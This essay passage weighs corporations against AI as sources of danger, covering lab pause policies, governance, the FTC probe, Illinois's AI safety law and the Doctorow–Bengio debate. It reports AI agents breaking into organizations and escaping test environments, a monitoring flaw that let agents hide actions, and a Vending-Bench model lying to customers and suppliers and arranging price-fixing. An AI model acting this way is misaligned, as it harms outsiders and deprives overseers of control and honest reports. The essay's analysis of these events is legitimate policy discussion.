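Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic with safety as their main concern, and the company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy and dropped that promise, as Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The usual argument for such a condition is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones take the lead and nobody is safer. That may be true, but every company in a race can make the same argument.

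In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, an agreed pace for the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The following month Anthropic published a prospectus for investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that, as in September, the company will admit evaluators without waiting for others but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also reports that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company says it will otherwise lose to its rivals.

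Anthropic's position resembles that of the fish farmers in *Meditations on Moloch*, who would all be better off if everyone used filters, though none can afford to be the only one. But the farmers were making almost nothing, whereas Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, and could survive a slow year. Its commitment to roughly $800 billion of computing power, about six times what it has on hand, makes slowing down harder. It can pay for that only if its revenue keeps growing quickly, so some of the pressure on Anthropic comes from its own contracts.

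However, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused pre-release reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after its models broke into three organizations during badly configured tests.

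OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error on 20 September to gain limited access to the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted at most eleven days. In the meantime, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests.

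The pauses were probably not very expensive, although neither company has published a figure. Pausing training for a week or two delays future products, but the company can still sell its existing ones. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a larger sacrifice, since OpenAI had already paid to develop the model and its rivals gained time to catch up.

The companies' motives are hard to tell, because law, reputation and conscience all gave them reasons to act as they did. A company that cared only about profit could have made every one of these decisions. Breaking into other people's computers is a crime in most countries, and few customers want an agent that exceeds its authority. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and any of them might sue. Its staff may also have been sincerely alarmed.

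They refute the strongest version of the pessimists' view, that competition makes any pause impossible, but they don't show that a company would give up profits to protect people who couldn't hurt it. Companies have most reason to prevent harm that comes to light within days. Hugging Face had already announced the attack when OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible, whereas DuPont's neighbours took decades to find out what was in their water.

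Outsiders also still have to take much of what AI companies say on trust. In a pilot review published in October, the research groups METR and Redwood Research described a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

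### Companies with a different legal purpose

If the problem is an ordinary company's goal, founders can try to write a different one into the company's legal structure. Anthropic and OpenAI's business are both public benefit corporations. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that the company is incorporated in Delaware, where the law requires directors of such corporations to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of other people the business affects.

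This would have helped Henry Ford, who could have defended his cheap cars as part of the company's purpose. It would have done much less for DuPont's neighbours, because only shareholders with a fairly large stake can sue to make directors do the balancing. The courts will also accept almost any balance that informed and disinterested directors strike. The form therefore lets conscientious directors forgo some profit but rarely forces any director to.

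Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. But according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), the seven founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as leaving the founders largely in charge, since they and the employees can overrule the trust. The trust would take over once enough founders had left. He considers the trust a sensible governing body but not one designed for AI safety.

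Newmark and Buckmaster wanted similar protection for craigslist, but a court stopped them. Anthropic's arrangement has a better legal footing because investors know about it before they buy. Outside shareholders can't vote out the founders for being too cautious, but no one else can easily remove them for being reckless either, so for now the public's protection under this structure depends on the founders' judgment.

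Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 to sell shares on the Nasdaq. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that the company hopes to raise about $100 billion, and that people familiar with the plans expect a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns that AI could evolve beyond people's ability to understand and control it, and suggests a potential market of $40 trillion, the estimated value of the world's knowledge work. Investors who pay such a price will expect very fast growth. Even if they can't outvote the founders, a falling share price would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and keep employees who are paid partly in shares.

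OpenAI has moved further from its original design. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and when it set up a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped investors' returns. In a 2021 interview that Lovely quotes, Altman explained that with very powerful AI, "you do not want an incentive to maximize profit indefinitely". In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with a public benefit corporation whose investors hold ordinary shares with uncapped returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors.

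The foundation still has the formal power to dismiss a chief executive who puts profit before safety. The board had the same power in 2023, but when it dismissed Sam Altman, pressure from the staff and the main investor led to his return within five days. The foundation's new wealth consists mostly of OpenAI shares, so a decision that hurt the company would shrink the foundation's budget.

### Telling an AI to make a profit

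Anderljung worried about AI systems that companies train to maximize profit. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has tried something milder by telling a general-purpose model to run a small business.

In 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic put a version of Claude in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in an experiment called Project Vend. They instructed Claude to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers by message. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. It gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and the shop lost money. Anthropic suspected that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made it too eager to please.

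Later models did better at this kind of work, but some behaved worse. Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a year, buying from suppliers by email. In the second version, Andon Labs tells the model to "do whatever it takes" to maximize its bank balance. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had finished with about $8,000 on average, the highest score at the time.

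It had got there partly by cheating people. It promised a customer a refund but decided not to send it, reasoning that every dollar counted. It told suppliers it would buy only from them while buying from others, and it invented lower quotes from their competitors. In a version of the test where several models ran competing machines, it persuaded its rivals to fix prices, though nobody had suggested this, and responded with approval when they raised theirs.

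The instruction to do "whatever it takes" explains some of this, because it sounds like permission. A model also told to keep customers happy might have sent the refund. The model may also have realized that it was in a simulation, where lying to a supplier harms no one. But Andon Labs gives every model in the test the same instruction, and they don't all behave alike, so training must matter too. A human manager given the same instruction by an employer would not normally take it to include price-fixing. A company can't rely on better wording either, since METR's requests not to cheat did little to reduce reward hacking.

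A fairer test would give the same model different instructions, from "make a reasonable profit within the law" to "do whatever it takes". If the model lied only under the harsher instruction, the employer would be mainly responsible, and AI would resemble the management consultancy in Chiang's McKinsey essay. If it also lied under the milder one, even a decent employer would have reason to worry. In either case, an owner who profits from high prices doesn't need to ask the model to form a cartel, and may prefer not to read its emails to find out whether it has.

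## Does the comparison draw attention away from artificial agents?

The AI model that fixed prices in Andon Labs's simulation could alarm people who distrust companies as much as people who distrust machines, yet the two groups often accuse each other of changing the subject. Critics of AI-risk arguments say that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from the harm companies are already doing. Yudkowsky says that calling corporations "the real danger" can be a way to derail a discussion about AI.

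### Two accusations of distraction

*Big bang, low bar*, an article about how people assess risks in public debate, discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Britain's House of Lords took a milder position, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. It thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation, but its committee did not rule out a catastrophe.

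A writer in The Wire Science asks why the people who build AI and profit from it are leading the calls to worry about extinction. He suggests one reason is that warning about a hypothetical threat is far easier for them than dealing with the harm AI already does. In 2017 Chiang rejected the idea of a deliberate ploy, but this explanation doesn't require anyone to lie, since an executive could sincerely fear extinction and still find it more comfortable to discuss than his company's layoffs.

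The critics are right only if warnings about the future reduce what people do about the present. It isn't enough that companies prefer one topic to the other. The catastrophe would also have to be fairly unlikely, because a serious danger would deserve some of the time that legislators now spend on other things.

After listing the ways corporations differ from a superintelligence, Yudkowsky ends Arbital's entry on corporations by responding to two claims. He argues that people who say superintelligences will be no more dangerous than corporations are making a mistake about AI, since having a precedent doesn't make a thing harmless. He accuses people who say that corporations are the real danger of derailing the discussion, unless they have already argued that superintelligences are harmless or sufficiently improbable.

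Yudkowsky in effect puts the burden of proof on whoever changes the subject, which seems fair, though it doesn't tell anyone what the subject should be. Chiang's 2017 essay fails this test because it told readers not to worry about DeepMind while saying little about AI itself. Someone who thinks that companies and AI are both dangerous passes easily. The rule also applies to someone who brings up superintelligence while warehouse workers are discussing how Amazon treats them. That person ought to show that superintelligence is likely enough to justify the interruption.

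Derailing is a fault in an argument whether or not it distracts the audience. Yudkowsky offers no evidence that people who hear the comparison worry less about AI, so he hasn't shown that it draws attention away from AI.

### What extinction headlines do to other worries

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the critics' accusation in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody could take part twice.

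Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that style differences wouldn't affect the answers. Depending on the experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how much they would matter.

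The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on ratings of immediate harm was less consistent:

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
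| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs because they were testing 69 hypotheses, all registered in advance. Even if none of the effects were real, they could expect three or four p-values below 0.05 by luck.

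Only one result supports the critics. In the May experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger experiment in June didn't reproduce it. After reading about extinction, participants still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

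*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites this study and argues that people should generally assume such claims of distraction are false. It notes that Hoes called the extinction stories "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result, so any bias she had was probably against that result. Hoes draws a more limited conclusion in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically draw attention away from present problems.

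Hoes is right to be cautious. Participants could raise both ratings at once, whereas a parliament has to choose how to use its limited sitting days. Five headlines also can't show what years of news coverage would do. The House of Lords was worried about policymakers, whom the experiments didn't study.

The study doesn't test Yudkowsky's accusation. One group read about immediate harms, but reading a headline about biased software is different from reading that companies are the real danger. A better test would give some people an essay like Chiang's and others an essay about companies that never mentions AI, then ask everyone how much they feared losing control of machines and how they would divide a fixed sum between addressing that risk and addressing the harm companies do. Chiang's essay might reduce the fear by persuading readers that it is a delusion of billionaires, or increase it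 by reminding them how hard it is to control a powerful system with goals of its own.

Talking about companies might even help people who fear AI win support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction haven't mobilized the public for long because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and don't see how extinction relates to their own lives. They say concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. A campaigner who fears superintelligence might therefore do better to start with layoffs, although her recruits might lose interest once they win rules about them.

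### Doctorow's offer to people who fear AI

In April 2026 Doctorow put the comparison directly to Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known people who fear AI, when they appeared in Montreal with the writer and film-maker Astra Taylor. Bengio shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, and he expects AI to become much more powerful. He started LawZero, an initiative that aims to create an international consortium to produce safe, open and auditable AI as a "digital public good".

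Doctorow opens *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, published on his blog Pluralistic the following week, by admitting that he doesn't think AI is intelligent or that current techniques will make it so. He calls worrying about intelligent AI a distraction at best and a cynical marketing ploy at worst.

He has other fears about AI. He expects salesmen to persuade bosses to replace workers with software that can't do their jobs. Seven companies make up 35% of the S&P 500, and he thinks they are heading for bankruptcy because they keep passing the same $100 billion IOU around. He expects the chatbots to disappear when these companies collapse, after the workers who knew how to do the jobs have scattered. He compares AI to asbestos in the walls and expects our descendants to spend generations removing it.

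Bengio repeatedly told the audience that the possibility of superhuman AI made it wildly irresponsible not to take precautions. This reminded Doctorow of Pascal's wager, the argument that people should try to believe in God because they have only finite pleasures to lose if he doesn't exist and an eternity in heaven to gain if he does. Doctorow asks how anyone would know that they had lost the AI version of this bet. By his count, people have already spent more than $1.4 trillion trying to build a god. Sam Altman says it will take another $2 trillion to $3 trillion. Musk wants to take the solar system apart to capture all the sun's light, and Doctorow says that if that failed, they could try more suns.

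This is a good joke about Altman and Musk, but a poor reply to Bengio. The money went to building AI, while Bengio was asking for protection against it. His argument also differs from Pascal's, which is supposed to work however small the chance that God exists. In a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI could lead to an outcome such as human extinction. People routinely take precautions against less likely disasters. But a warning without a date can never turn out to be wrong, so people who warn about AI should have an answer to Doctorow's question.

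Doctorow then looks for common ground with Bengio. He says he too is terrified of artificial lifeforms that people built and can no longer control, but he means limited liability corporations, which already exist. He says they corrupt public knowledge and have conquered legislatures, agencies and courts. In his 2015 column, he had argued that people who fear AI are really afraid of corporations. He now accepts that Bengio is afraid of AI and suggests that they work together.

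He also wants "international digital public goods", meaning free, open and auditable software for every purpose and device, to replace the products of American technology companies. He considers this urgent because Donald Trump could order John Deere to switch off all the tractors in a country or, to take Greenland, could cut Denmark off from Microsoft's office software and the systems that run its phones. In both examples the companies follow a president's orders, which doesn't fit his description of corporations that nobody controls.

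Doctorow makes what he calls "a pretty solid offer" to people who fear AI. He says they should treat the fight against corporations as the prototype for their own project. Defeating the corporations may leave the people trying to build superhuman AI without the means to do it. He promises that if the danger remains, he will help mobilize the victorious programmers against it.

### Whether companies can come first

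Whether Bengio should accept Doctorow's offer and help break the power of corporations first depends mainly on timing. Suppose that takes fifteen years. If superhuman AI is fifty years away or impossible, Bengio loses little by helping Doctorow first. If it is ten years away, the programmers will arrive five years too late. Doctorow doesn't expect such AI, while Pluralistic describes Bengio as very certain that it is coming soon. Bengio could therefore accept the offer only if he already agreed with Doctorow about AI.

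Fifteen years may be optimistic. The American government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won in August 2024. The judge decided on remedies in September 2025 and refused to make Google sell its web browser. ChatGPT didn't exist when the case began, but by the end the judge had to consider how chatbots were changing the market. This one case took nearly five years, whereas Claude came to lead a quarter of Anthropic's AI research within six months, by the company's own count.

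Doctorow has a better argument when he says that defeating the corporations might also stop the AI. Companies build the most capable systems with investors' money, so cutting off that money would slow them down, and a stock market crash could do this without any campaign. But replacing Denmark's office software would take little money from OpenAI, and governments could continue the work if companies stopped.

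The two men also want public goods that are less alike than they sound. An engineer can read the code that runs a tractor and find the part that lets the manufacturer switch it off. A model like Claude is mostly an enormous set of numbers produced by training, and researchers can't yet reliably tell from them whether it will cheat. Openness is also riskier with AI, because someone who publishes a model that turns out to be good at designing weapons can't recall the copies.

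But Doctorow's project would give some protection even against machines he doesn't believe in. Software that many people have checked carefully should have fewer flaws for AI agents to exploit, which would help organizations like those that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into.

The two projects can proceed at the same time. The people who could write tractor software and those who study deceptive models are mostly different people. The projects would compete for funding and politicians' time, though some laws would help with both problems.

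### Where the remedies meet and where they part

| Remedy | Effect on the power of companies | Effect on the danger from AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust | Limits what one company can impose on everyone else | Little direct effect, and more competitors may mean more haste |
| Liability | Makes companies pay for harm to outsiders | Encourages care, but works badly if the harm exceeds what a company can pay |
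| Outside audit | Exposes harm that a company would rather hide | May reveal weak controls, if the auditor can recognize them |
| Slower development | Gives the law time to catch up, but leaves existing power in place | Gives researchers more time to make systems safe |

Liability appeals to both sides because a court doesn't have to decide whether the company or the machine is the real danger. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each on 14 October. It wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy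 policies.

On 26 October, the day Anthropic filed its prospectus, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) gives background, including an Anthropic model's false homicide report to the Philadelphia police in July. The agency hasn't announced legal action against either company.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that companies must answer for the harm their chatbots do. According to Infobae, he also said that the records showed the systems following instructions, not acting on their own. This won't reassure people who fear AI, because an agent that breaks into a real company after being told to win a hacking exercise is following instructions too, much as Musk's strawberry picker does. But Ferguson's conclusion about companies doesn't depend on whether the agent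 was following instructions or acting on its own, because the company chose to run it in either case.

Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, contrasts the FTC's new investigation with its 2024 inquiry into how the partnerships of Microsoft, Amazon and Google with AI developers might affect competition. The earlier inquiry was closer to Chiang's worry about the power of a few large companies. Ending a partnership might make the market fairer, but it wouldn't stop an agent from escaping its test environment.

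Liability usually comes after the harm. Illinois is trying to find problems earlier with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) quotes him warning against letting a few actors "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people". The bill's sponsor in the state senate, Mary Edly-Allen, said that if people taught AI to fish, "it might just empty the whole river trying to figure out how". She and Pritzker supported the same law, though his warning is about externalities and hers roughly describes a paperclip maximizer.

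Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the law's main duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million a year that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that help someone make weapons of mass destruction, that commit cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or that evade their developer's or user's control.

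From 2028, these companies must publish a plan for managing such risks and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) adds that the plan must cover models a company uses only internally. Critical incidents can include a model deceiving its developer outside a controlled test to evade oversight, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

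A similar law for chemicals might have helped DuPont's neighbours, since the company knew C8 was in their water and no outsider had a right to check. But an auditor that depends on the company for its fee may hesitate to criticize it. A company could also comply fully with the law and still release a dangerous model. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments, which is a reasonable worry when a model might be hiding something.

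Anthropic supported the law, but the penalties are also small. A large developer faces up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. By the reasoning in the DuPont case, a company that cared only about profit would not spend more than $1 million to avoid a first penalty, even if detection were certain. It might worry more about losing customers or facing other lawsuits.

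The two sides are more likely to disagree about antitrust. In Alexander's example of the lake, a single owner of all the farms would put a filter on each one, because his own waste would otherwise wipe out his profits. If a court divided his business among a thousand owners, the pollution would return. Similarly, splitting an AI company into five could create five companies that rush to beat each other. Monopoly still wouldn't be safe, since the single owner would have no financial reason to care about people who swim in the lake. But an agreement among rivals to slow down could violate antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce.

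Amodei wants the industry to slow down, but Doctorow told Salon in June 2026, "I don't think we need a moratorium on AI." Doctorow wants people who blow up hospitals to face war crimes tribunals, whether or not software chose the target. He calls AI in warfare an "accountability sink", meaning something people can blame so that nobody has to answer for a decision.

This is a good reply to a general who blames his software, but it works only if a person made the decision and a court still exists afterwards. Doctorow recalls fearing, as a child in the 1980s, that an automated system would mistake a flock of seagulls for missiles and start a nuclear war. No court could have remedied that, and the machine he feared didn't need to be intelligent. He says the problem in such cases is the nuclear weapons, not the AI, which is true, but governments still have to decide how much control to give machines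 while the weapons exist.

A government could set a slower pace itself, so companies wouldn't have to agree on one. This would also give courts and auditors more time to catch up, which people who mainly distrust companies should want. But it wouldn't help a warehouse worker whose employer already uses software to watch her all day.
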